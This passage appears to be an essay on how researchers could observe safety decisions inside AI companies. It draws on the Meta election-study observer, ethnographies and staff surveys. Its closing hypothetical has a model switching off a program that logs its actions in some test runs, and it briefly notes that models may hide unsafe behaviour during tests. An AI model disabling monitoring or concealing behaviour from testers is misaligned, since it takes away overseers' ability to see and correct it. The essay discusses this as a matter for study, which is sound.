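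*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one. Its members draw on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (concern for the far future) and the study of threats to human existence. The term "epistemic culture" comes from Knorr Cetina, who did one of the early laboratory studies, and refers to the ways a group produces knowledge and passes it on.

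Ahmed and colleagues describe four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, technical research, and prize competitions. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discusses it on a forum, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The student still reads safety papers on the same forums after work. Prize pools of up to $1 million attract other newcomers, and some of the contests take place at ordinary academic conferences. Many newcomers have no connection with effective altruism, but Ahmed argues that they still pass through institutions its supporters have shaped. She worries that one way of thinking about safety could crowd out other approaches, such as work on discriminatory hiring software.

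Most of this work analyzes the community's money, institutions and published output, and has little in common with Latour's twenty-one months at the Salk Institute. The method is good for finding out how a funder, a forum and a career adviser are connected. But it probably makes the community look more closely connected than it is, because anyone who starts from a single fund's grants will find people who share a funder. Still, the community survived the fund's collapse, so it cannot have depended entirely on that money.

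Ahmed is not a neutral observer either. In the podcast, she spoke of how quickly universities and other institutions "fell for this hype", and the paper appeared in a special issue on the industry's power. Some of the contributors discuss the special issue in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

A second project by the same group came closer to safety practice. They asked people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, what they did every day and how they knew they were making progress. Princeton CITP, the university centre where the group worked, announced a talk on the project as research in progress. The answers would still be the researchers' own descriptions of their work, and someone would have to watch them work to check those descriptions.

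### What people in the field reply

A member of LessWrong, one of the forums in the study, posted the paper's abstract and introduction there. The post drew three short comments, including one from a reader who found the introduction hard to read and could not find the main point. A commenter on Ahmed's 2023 essay made the more useful objection that AI risk now interested computer security experts and even the British prime minister, so newcomers would soon outnumber the people already in the field and change its character.

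Many newcomers have entered the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. But MATS gets money from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, which makes it the kind of institution Ahmed had in mind. The field can therefore grow while people still enter it through the same few institutions.

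Critics within the field mostly accept that it is insular. Transformer describes researchers in London and the Bay Area who work with, live with and date each other, and whose friends and partners often work at the AI companies. It also reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

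Some researchers defend these close ties because they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

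There is a little evidence on how this affects the research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. One person did all the coding and the sample is tiny, but independent checks would have to be uncommon for all ten papers to lack one.

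Close ties do not make people agree, however. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which the interviewer asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others. When asked about the community's mistakes, some mentioned insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument. Others criticised support for the leading AI companies, or campaigns for what they saw as an unhelpful pause in development.

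### An anthropologist at Burning Man

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral student in anthropology at Yale, is doing research much closer to traditional fieldwork. *Encoding the Future*, the summary of a grant he received in April 2024, describes his plan to study generative AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area through participant observation, interviews and media analysis. He wanted to know how they used two imagined futures, one in which AI makes humanity flourish and one in which it destroys civilisation. He planned to study them both at official industry sites and outside work.

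Kaplan has published one field essay from this project, *Technics in the Dust*, on CASTAC's anthropology blog. Many of the developers he met went to Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert, and at their urging he attended in August 2024. Volunteers told him and the other newcomers to roll in the alkaline dust, and he spent the week in a camp that, like all the others, had to build its own shelter and store its own water. The historian Fred Turner argued in 2009 that the festival gives technology workers a satisfaction their jobs often lack. Kaplan explains that many of these workers have little control over the products they build and rarely see the effects, whereas at Burning Man they live inside what they have made.

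Kaplan also noticed a similarity in ambition. Back in San Francisco, AI developers talked about reorganising society and even the human species, and wrote detailed scenarios and science fiction stories about the future they thought they were building. Kaplan reports that they take this seriously, though many outsiders dismiss it as hype. He does not claim that the developers got these ideas at the festival.

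This is valuable because Kaplan spent months among these people and could hear what they said outside interviews. But the essay contains no safety test and no argument about a launch. His dissertation may have more. According to his page at NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge, *Spencer Kaplan*, it examines why people who build some of the most capable AI systems often describe them as beyond comprehension and control, and how they study and deploy these systems with techniques borrowed from the human sciences and from the management of workers. His Foresight Institute page, also titled *Spencer Kaplan*, describes him as still writing the ethnography, with an internship at Microsoft Research planned for summer 2026. Until the ethnography appears, his fieldwork can't be cited as evidence of how a frontier company handles a warning.

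### Two journalists and what staff told them

In August 2019, Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office as a reporter for *MIT Technology Review*. She also interviewed nearly three dozen people for her article, which came out in February 2020. It describes a gap between the openness OpenAI professed and its growing secrecy and competitiveness.

She drew on a document about pay and promotion, which showed that OpenAI expected fairly junior technical staff to understand and internalise its charter (the statement of its mission) and the most senior to hold others to it. Employees who professed belief in the mission might have been sincere, but they were also meeting a job requirement.

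Hao arrived about six months after OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, so she had to learn about that decision from people who remembered it. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on about 300 interviews, and more than 90 of the people she spoke to were current or former OpenAI staff. None of the academic studies of responsible AI teams described so far has nearly as many interviewees from a single company. With so many sources, a reporter can compare several accounts of the same meeting, but people who left a company after a quarrel may be much more willing to talk than those who stayed.

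Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, she described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier companies about AI and its likely effects. Some of the researchers were friends or acquaintances and others were strangers.

Sun asked people in the AI industry what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many workers within a few years. It is not unusual for researchers to think there is perhaps a 10% chance that AI will kill everybody. When she asked why they were building it anyway, the most common answer was that success would bring enormous benefits, such as an end to disease. Many also thought that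 somebody would build it regardless, so they might as well try to make it safer and own a share of the result.

A few influential people went further. One man at a conference told Sun he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys" still being in charge. She heard such views in casual conversation and does not think they are common inside the companies.

Qureshi suggested that some of this was posturing or edgy humour. Sun agreed that people exaggerated, but said that jokes can let them express things they could not otherwise say, and that some people act on these beliefs. Young people she knew had taken jobs at AI companies because they feared that without shares in one they would end up in a "permanent underclass". A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half the students in the friend's year had decided to finish early to work at such companies.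 Career choices are better evidence of belief than jokes, although high salaries would attract many of the same people.

Sun's off-the-record promise probably got her franker answers than a named interview would have, but it also means nobody can check a quotation, count the answers or find out which company a person worked for. She may also have met an unusually worried group, since people who agree to spend an hour discussing AI's effects on society have presumably thought about them. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, is one of the career advisers that Ahmed identifies as a route into the safety community, so this account, like much of what outsiders know about the community, comes from people with some connection to it.

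### Why beliefs do not explain a release

Sun defends her approach by arguing that so few people build frontier AI that their personal beliefs can determine important decisions. She cites Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies, which she attributes to its leaders' principles because selling would have been more profitable. She may be right, but she is inferring their motive from the decision and their public statements. An observer who had attended the meetings would know whether anyone also raised export rules, security or the likely reaction in Washington.

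The beliefs that Sun describes could also support opposite decisions about a release. A manager who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody, and that a competitor will build it anyway, might delay a model for more tests because the danger is so great. The same manager might release it on time because a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. NASA's engineers accepted damaged seals for years, even though they did not want astronauts to die. To learn what a manager decided, and why, a researcher needs to know what the tests found, who saw the results, who could object, and what the people in charge thought would happen if they delayed.

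Company staff may not know these things either. A researcher on one team may have heard about a launch only when everyone else did. People who attended the same meeting may remember it differently, like the physicists who told Gusterson about the 1993 meeting on nuclear testing.

The most specific testimony about an internal decision process concerns the review of research before publication. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers and blog posts before they were published. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was sound, and that people therefore avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. If this is accurate, researchers who study OpenAI's safety work through its papers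 will not see the projects that staff chose not to start for this reason. This is one person's account, and it does not show how the company decides whether to release a model.

### Companies that study their own staff

No study by an independent observer inside a frontier company's safety team appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is research that companies do on themselves. Anthropic has published one such study in some detail, and other firms may have similar unpublished ones.

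In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and used software to analyse 200,000 records of work with Claude Code, its programming tool. About half of the respondents answered a post in the company's chat channels. To recruit the others, the researchers directly messaged 207 people on 20 teams, 31% of whom replied. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond.

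Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half felt they could fully hand over only 0–20% of their work. Several worried about what the researchers call the "paradox of supervision", in which engineers need programming skill to check Claude's code but may lose that skill by letting Claude write it. One worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely for their tasks than about losing the ability to do them alone. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only an experienced person would have seen its flaw.

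These remarks are evidence about safety practice, because the same staff check the code that trains and tests the models. They are also surprisingly frank, given that the first question on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name. The researchers acknowledge that people may have praised Claude more than they would have anonymously. Staff would presumably have been even more careful if asked about managers who overruled a safety test, but the study was about productivity and skills. Anthropic chose the subject, its employees did the research, and it published the results.

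Anthropic has also begun to let outsiders examine some of its data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot whose partners included METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such access can show researchers how people use Claude, but it does not let them observe meetings about whether to release it.

### Following work that agents do

An observer entering one of these companies now would find a different workplace from the one Hao visited in 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The Decoder's article on the same announcement gives a higher figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months.

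Jaton had already found programming hard to observe, and now the programmer may type a few sentences to an AI agent and leave. An observer at the engineer's desk would see those messages but miss most of the work. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the average number of messages a person sent per Claude Code session fell from 6.2 in February to 4.1 in August, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21.

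Talk between colleagues has changed too. One employee said work used to be a "gift economy of small favors", in which people asked each other for help with a script. The same employee called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". In the 2025 study, another said that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. Ethnographers have relied heavily on such exchanges, because people explain things to a colleague that they would not think to tell a visitor. For example, Latour learned why Nathan wanted a double check by hearing him explain it to a technician.

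Some of those explanations now exist in writing, because an engineer who asks an agent to rerun a safety test has to describe what to run and may add why. With access to the logs, a researcher could follow one change to a test from the engineer's request, through the agent's actions, to the comments of the automated reviewer that reads every proposed change at Anthropic. The researcher could then see what the human reviewer did with those comments and read what people wrote about the change in their chat channels. Latour used the same method to follow a sample from the bench to a published curve.

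Human code review, which The Decoder reports is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, deserves particular attention. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. That is a considerable help, but people may read code less carefully when they know a machine has checked it. An observer could time the reviews, note which files people open, and ask them what they would have looked for if the automated reviewer had found nothing.

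AI agents have also started to do safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

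A fieldworker with limited time should therefore try to be present when people write those rules, as Jaton was when the saliency researchers planned their ground truth. The discussion about what to reward may leave no record, whereas the agents' work leaves one that someone can read later if the company keeps it.

Logs are far too long for one person to read, so a researcher will probably use another model to summarise them, and the summary may omit a qualification. Anthropic already uses Claude to judge whether Claude's sessions succeeded. An agent's written account of its reasons may also be inaccurate, and Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during tests. Access will also be harder to negotiate, because the logs contain the code and methods that a company most wants to protect.

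Lab employees may not be able to fill the gaps. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An interviewer who asked that person how a test had come to give a wrong result would get an honest answer that didn't explain the error.

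## The independent observer of Meta's 2020 election studies, and the problem of capture

In June 2020 Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, began sitting in on video calls in which researchers at Meta (then called Facebook) and a group of outside academics planned studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Wagner was the project's rapporteur. His job was to watch the two groups work together and then say publicly whether the academics had kept their independence or Meta had shaped the research to suit its own interests. Like Latour, Gusterson and the Berkeley group, he had to worry about being captured himself, but he also had to look for capture in the academics he was observing.

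The studies were about social media, but an AI company could easily set up the same arrangement for research on its safety work and would probably describe the results as independent.

### The terms

Meta and the academics both had reasons to be wary. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, Meta had been anxious about sharing data since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which began with an academic research partnership. In a later project, Social Science One, Meta took so long to produce data that the biggest backers quit, and some of the data turned out to be wrong. But Meta's researchers wanted scholars and policymakers to take their work seriously, and the academics wanted to run experiments they couldn't run without the company.

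Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin led the 17 academics. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from Tucker's research centre, CSMaP, sets out the main terms. The academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. The lead authors were all academics and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not censor findings. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Wagner was neither a paid employee of Meta nor a member of the academic team, and he would not be an author of the team's papers.

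The observer had a great deal of access. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he described more than 500 hours of observation across 350 online meetings and two days of meetings in person. He also held 41 interviews with people on the project and read emails, drafts, governing documents and the journals' reviews of the papers. He mentioned meetings between Meta's researchers and the academics, and some that the academics held alone, but none that Meta's researchers held alone, so he was less well placed to learn what Meta's researchers said to each other.

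### Why he praised the work but not the arrangement

The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In three experiments, Meta changed the feeds of volunteers for three months around the election. Some saw posts in reverse chronological order, some saw no reshared posts, and some saw a third fewer posts from people who shared their politics. These changes greatly altered what people saw but had no measurable effect on how polarised they were.

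Wagner published his assessment, "Independence by Permission", in *Science* alongside the papers. He called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". He had watched Meta's researchers and the academics argue about methods, with Meta's researchers volunteering suggestions and the academics making the final choice. But he did not want other companies and universities to copy the arrangement. He set out conditions that such research would have to meet to be truly independent, and went through them with Hendrix.

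| Wagner's condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The study does not rely wholly on the company for money | Meta paid for it |
| Researchers have the raw data | Only Meta's staff had it, though the academics could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen |
| Researchers can learn from insiders how the platform works | They learned a lot, but possibly only what they knew to ask about |
| Researchers guide the order of the work | Both sides agreed on the order, but Meta steered the discussion |

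The academics went without the raw data partly by choice. Scholars who work with a social media company often become its temporary employees, which lets them handle the data themselves. The team refused to do this because they wanted no financial tie to Meta.

It is harder to judge whether Meta's staff told the academics everything. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. One group of academics wanted network data, which show who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted their paper, one of them said it would have been nice to have such data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used some, because another paper in the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had been holding back or the two sides had misunderstood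 each other. Either way, the academics finished their paper without data they might have obtained by asking differently.

The academics were also in a hurry, since the team formed in the spring of an election year. Wagner said in *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (Times Higher Education, 2023) that they had quickly made many decisions that nobody should repeat. He recommended more preparation time, and legal protection for company researchers who tell outsiders how their platforms work.

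### The feed that changed during the experiment

A year later, critics found a problem that Wagner's conditions did not cover. Guess and colleagues had run an experiment comparing a chronological feed with Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm ranks. They reported that the proportion of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which made the algorithm seem to protect users from misinformation.

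But the ranked feed differed somewhat from the normal one, because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The changes were intended to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a different Meta dataset and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% in a period from 3 November to the following March.

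If the temporary changes caused all of that drop and had been in force throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, rather than 41% less. This estimate is rough because almost six weeks of the experiment came before the drop began, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of rumours after the election may have hidden some of the effect.

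Guess and colleagues had warned in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. When the criticism appeared, Meta and its research partners replied that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta added that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing at the time. One of the journal's editors thought no correction was necessary but worried about how people would cite the paper with another election coming.

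The reply addresses the charge that Meta wrote the conclusions, which was not the main problem. A reader of the abstract would still assume that the result was about Facebook's everyday algorithm. If Meta did tell the academics about the changes, the academics share responsibility for leaving them out. The changes were not secret, since Platformer mentioned them when the papers were released, but Bagchi and colleagues point out that the public still does not know when most of the 63 took effect or what each one did.

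Wagner's role was not well suited to finding this, because someone who attends research meetings can follow how a team analyses its data but may not hear what engineers elsewhere in the company are doing to the product. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could deliberately change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it. There is no sign that Meta did so in 2020, when it had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the election. AI companies also update their models and filters often, so anyone observing a safety test should record which version the testers used and ask what changed during the test.

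### How the host gains influence

Meta's influence came mostly from decisions made earlier, about what to study and when, and Wagner did not find that it had dictated any result. Some of the academics wanted to design new features and test whether they would reduce polarisation. Meta let them remove or rearrange parts of the existing product, but not design anything that would give its engineers new work. The experiments could therefore show that some simple changes did little, but not whether a better design would do more.

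Other researchers have since tested a new design without needing a platform's permission. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes a commentary by Tucker and Jenny Allen on a study in which reranking posts that expressed hostility towards the other party affected polarisation. This study differs too much from the earlier ones to refute their results, but it suggests that the question Meta ruled out was a good one.

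The order of the papers also helped Meta. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. Wagner thought a cynic could say that Meta wanted the first headlines to clear Facebook. But experiments are the quickest studies to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, so the academics had their own good reasons to agree. One alternative was to start with a broad study of how information moves through Facebook. Its lead author was an assistant professor who needed the paper to get tenure.

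A host can also control what outsiders see by choosing how to classify the data. In *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, critics of the project argue that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories produce findings that others cannot replicate. In the most extreme case, a host can erase evidence, and an observer who comes later would not know to ask for it. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told US senators in written answers that the company had erased interview data about sexual harm to a child under 13 because it considered them "too risky". A Meta spokesperson had denied that the company had a blanket ban on research about under-13s, but that does not settle whether it erased these data.

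The threat of losing access can influence an observer even if nobody mentions it. Bagchi and colleagues did their analysis without Meta's involvement but under a data-sharing agreement, and Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022. A fieldworker who hopes to return next year has a similar reason to be tactful, particularly after a company has cut someone off, as happened to Scheuerman. A reviewer of drafts may also influence the text without deleting a sentence, if the writer leaves out whatever might start an argument.

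Friendship is harder to regulate. By 2023, many of the academics and Meta researchers trusted each other and wanted to divide reporters' questions among themselves. Wagner was also impressed by the people who do research inside platforms, although he told Hendrix that he was not sleeping any better about social media and politics, only differently. He was probably right about the researchers, and a rapporteur who disliked everyone at Meta would have been no more reliable.

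### Money and jobs

The academics on the project refused Meta's money, which is less common in their field than readers of its journals might think. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees. At least one such author appeared on 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles contained any sign of a link to industry. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with such a link.

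The ties were concentrated among a small group. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had ties. About a third of the academic editors who handled the papers also had ties, as did 30% of the reviewers whose names the journals printed. A company or journal that looks for an experienced outsider to check such research will therefore often find someone with ties to industry.

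These figures do not show that anyone's findings were wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues count a whole article as tied to industry if one author in twenty once wrote a paper with, say, a Microsoft employee, even if the new article is about Facebook. Their evidence on topics is more troubling, because industry ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards the first subject or supported scholars who already preferred it. Either way, readers end up with more studies of users' mistakes than of the product's design.

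Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not count ties in AI research, where the proportions could be quite different. But people who study how companies build AI sometimes take jobs at such companies, as Passi did, or internships, as Kaplan planned to.

None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. Such jobs also teach researchers things that outsiders don't know, as Passi's first one did. But a doctoral student who is the only outsider in a meeting of possible employers has a reason to be careful about what they write in the thesis. The student may not notice this influence, and readers can't see it in a funding statement, because no money has changed hands.

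### The case for getting involved

Some researchers think observers should not aim for distance. In "embedded ethics", an ethicist or social scientist joins a development team and raises problems while the team can still change the design. In collaborative ethnography, the people under study help decide what to investigate and how to interpret it. *'We have opened a can of worms'* (Domínguez Hernández and Owen, 2024) uses collaborative ethnography to promote responsible AI. It starts from the complaint that social scientists and computer scientists ask overlapping questions about ethics and fairness but rarely work on them together.

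The fieldwork for the migraine system changed its design, which is good evidence that involvement can help. An embedded researcher would be there from the start, unlike the ethics staff whom product teams consulted too late. Involvement also seems fairer to the staff, who might otherwise give up hours of their time and have to wait three years to read in a journal what was wrong.

If Wagner had been advising the academics rather than observing them, he could have suggested that they ask Meta what other network data it had. This might have improved the paper, but he would then have been judging a study he had helped to shape. Passi's records of modelling decisions raise the same difficulty.

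An observer's involvement turns into endorsement when the company can use the observer's name to reassure people who have no other way of checking, not simply when the observer helps or likes the team. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) introduced Wagner as an independent observer and quoted his summary that the feed changes "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge". It then said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner had concluded, in the same article Meta was quoting, that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

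Meta quoted a real finding from the observer's article, and anyone could look up the rest. An embedded ethicist who reported only to the team leader could not have corrected the company publicly. An AI company that wants both advice and an independent account should therefore get them from different people. The adviser can say which problems the team fixed, but should not be the one to tell the public that the team's safety work is sound.

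### Which safeguards would help

Outside funding removes one reason to please the host, but it did not give the academics on the Meta project control over the data or the order of the papers. They could find other money for assistants and even for their own public relations firm, but Wagner doubts that researchers in many other countries could do the same. An outside funder may also have its own interests, as when donors with a stake in the AI safety community pay for research on it.

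Publication rights agreed in advance did more. Because the academics controlled the papers, Meta could not suppress an unwelcome result, and Wagner was free to publish his criticism in the same journal. But no such agreement stops a company from interpreting the results to suit itself. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the results added to evidence showing little sign that the main features of Meta's platforms alone caused harmful polarisation. Stroud told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was "not the statement we would make". Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers, but held it back when she and Tucker objected. Future agreements could also give researchers the right to publish first.

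The agreement should also include a deadline. Meta's leaders could not see the results until a few weeks before publication, a rule that protected the academics from pressure. But the first papers took three years, and Wagner thought that by then Meta was unlikely to make major changes in response before the 2024 election. An observer who finds a serious flaw in an AI company's tests cannot wait that long, so the agreement should allow urgent warnings before the full account is ready.

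Limiting the host's review to secrets is sensible only if the agreement defines a secret narrowly and someone else can check the host's claim that something is secret. Meta also had the right to reject study designs as impractical, and those judgments were especially hard to check because only its staff knew what was practical. The network data show how this can go wrong even when everyone is honest. A company that rejects a design should have to give its reason in writing and say whether anything similar is available.

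The NRC requires its resident inspectors to rotate, but rotation would suit fieldwork less well. It limits friendship and the hope of a job, but the observer leaves just as they are starting to understand the place. Wagner had followed the project for years, so he could connect the refusal of network data with a remark made after the paper was accepted. If a company or funder insists on rotation, the next observer should overlap with the last one for a few months.

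Two observers could check each other's judgment, as the Berkeley researchers tried to do by spreading out around the ship. Wagner worked alone, so readers have only his judgment of when Meta was steering the research and when it was giving good advice. A second observer would be most useful if the company had not chosen them and they began with different suspicions from the first. The academic team had some of this variety, because several members were longstanding critics of Meta. Sagan's archives provided a different kind of check on the Berkeley group, since they did not depend on friendly relations on board. But the company would have to trust each extra observer with its secrets.

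The easiest safeguard is to publish what the host refused. Wagner did some of this, which is how readers know about the network data and the forbidden new features. *Transparent qualitative model-building in high-stakes digital governance*, a protocol for research on elections, sets out a more systematic procedure. Before starting, researchers write down who arranged their access and whom they depend on, and they update these notes as they go. If everything comes through one office, they look for other accounts, and they make weaker claims where the dependence may have affected the evidence.

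Researchers cannot be trusted entirely to do this unchecked, because many in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample did not mention their ties. A funder or journal could require a list of every request made to the company, with the answer and the reason for it, and check the list with both sides. The list would not include anything nobody knew to ask for, so the company should also have to record changes to its product during the study. With both records, a reader of the chronological-feed paper could have seen the 63 changes, and the academics who wanted network data might have learned in time that another team had some.

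## What observation adds to surveys, interviews and public documents

Wagner learned about the missed network data from a chance remark, and an interviewer would have had little reason to ask about the data. Sociologists have argued for decades about how often observation reveals things that interviews would miss, and whether what people say is any guide to what they do.

### The dispute over talk and action

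*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) uses the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring how people behave from what they say. In its classic example, from the 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Only one business refused to serve them in 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds. Six months later, LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes.

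Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian found in 2005 that employers behaved worse than their survey answers suggested, whereas the hotels had behaved better. In the survey, which described an imaginary black applicant with a criminal record, 61.7% of employers said they were willing to hire him. When men presenting themselves this way applied for real jobs, employers called back 14.7% of them. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since only a real applicant has competitors, but the gap is very large. Interviews with AI staff could therefore make a company look either more careless or more careful than it is.

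Jerolmack and Khan do not think most of these people were lying. They cite an earlier researcher who found that factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. He concluded that their answers reflected how often they pictured themselves going. People also adjust to what others in the room seem to expect, and an interview can't reproduce that. A research director might sincerely tell an interviewer that he would delay any model with an unexplained test result, and then face such a result two days before a launch, among eight colleagues who have already agreed on the date.

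Ethnographers hear misleading talk too, but they can compare it with what people do next. One of Jerolmack and Khan's examples comes from Alice Goffman's fieldwork with young men in Philadelphia. A man she calls Mike said he had missed Parents' Day at his son's school because the police had a warrant for his arrest. After paying his son's overdue school fees, he went proudly to a meeting with the teachers. Goffman concluded that citing the warrant had let him avoid admitting that he couldn't pay. An engineer could likewise say that a deadline prevented a test that the team had already decided not to run.

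Lamont and Swidler (2014) reply in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* that asking only whether attitudes predict behaviour is too narrow. They use interviews to find out how people classify each other, what they imagine, and what lets them feel they are good people. Swidler pressed her interviewees for examples and challenged their reasoning to learn the range of arguments they could draw on. The same technique could reveal what a safety researcher regards as a serious risk and which colleagues they consider reckless.

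Lamont and Swidler also point out that an observer can miss much of what influences the people in a room, such as a prison record or a family that would help in an emergency. In an AI company, these influences might include a work visa, unvested shares, or a job offer from a competitor. Lamont and Swidler add that fieldwork, like interviewing, is an artificial situation because the researcher creates it. This argument is weaker, since a launch meeting, unlike an interview, would take place without the researcher.

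Other replies the same year included Cerulo's *Reassessing the Problem* (2014), which tried to moderate the critique, and *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014). Tavory (2020), looking back on the dispute in *Interviews and Inference*, notes the argument that talk is itself a kind of action. This is plainly true in a safety team, where people object to a launch or approve it by talking. But Jerolmack and Khan had already accepted that speech is behaviour, and had denied only that a researcher can infer other behaviour from it. When a manager tells an interviewer how he approves launches, he is only describing an act that has consequences.

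The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Lamont and Swidler accept that observation is better for studying how people interact. Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events and that people's answers to pollsters predict their votes well, but they ask researchers who rely on people's statements to show that such statements predict conduct. Nobody seems to have done this for frontier AI companies by comparing what staff say about launches with what they do during one. *Nose to Glass* (2020) similarly criticized research on responsible AI for relying on interviews with individuals although teams build the systems.

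### A hypothetical request for a delay

In this invented example, a company plans to release a model on a Thursday. On Monday a tester finds that in 6 of 200 test runs, the model switched off a program that records its actions. The head of the safety team wants three weeks to find the cause. A colleague tells her that the research director will never agree, so she sends a written request for one week.

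On Tuesday nine people meet to discuss it. An engineer suggests that a fault in the test setup caused the six results. The tester checked two of them that morning and found no such fault, but says nothing. The product manager asks whether to log the problem as "possible loss of control" or "test environment issue", and by the end of the meeting everyone is using the second phrase. They agree to repeat the test and, if the result is clean, to release the model the following Monday. That evening the research director and the product manager agree in private messages that the Monday release date is final.

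The team adds an instruction telling the model to leave the recording program alone, then repeats the test. This time the model does not switch the program off in any of 200 runs, and the company releases the model on Monday, four days late.

| Source | What it would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The threshold for loss of control, and who must approve a release above it | Everything that happened that week |
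| System card, the report a company publishes with a model | The clean result, perhaps with a line about a fault in the first test | The request for a delay, and possibly the added instruction |
| Anonymous staff survey | The share of staff who say they have held back a safety concern | Which concern it was, and whether it was justified |
| Interviews six months later | The request, the disagreement, and the reasons people now give | Whatever people have forgotten, never noticed or prefer not to tell |
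| Direct observation | The shortened request, the change of label and the altered test | The private messages, and how common such weeks are |

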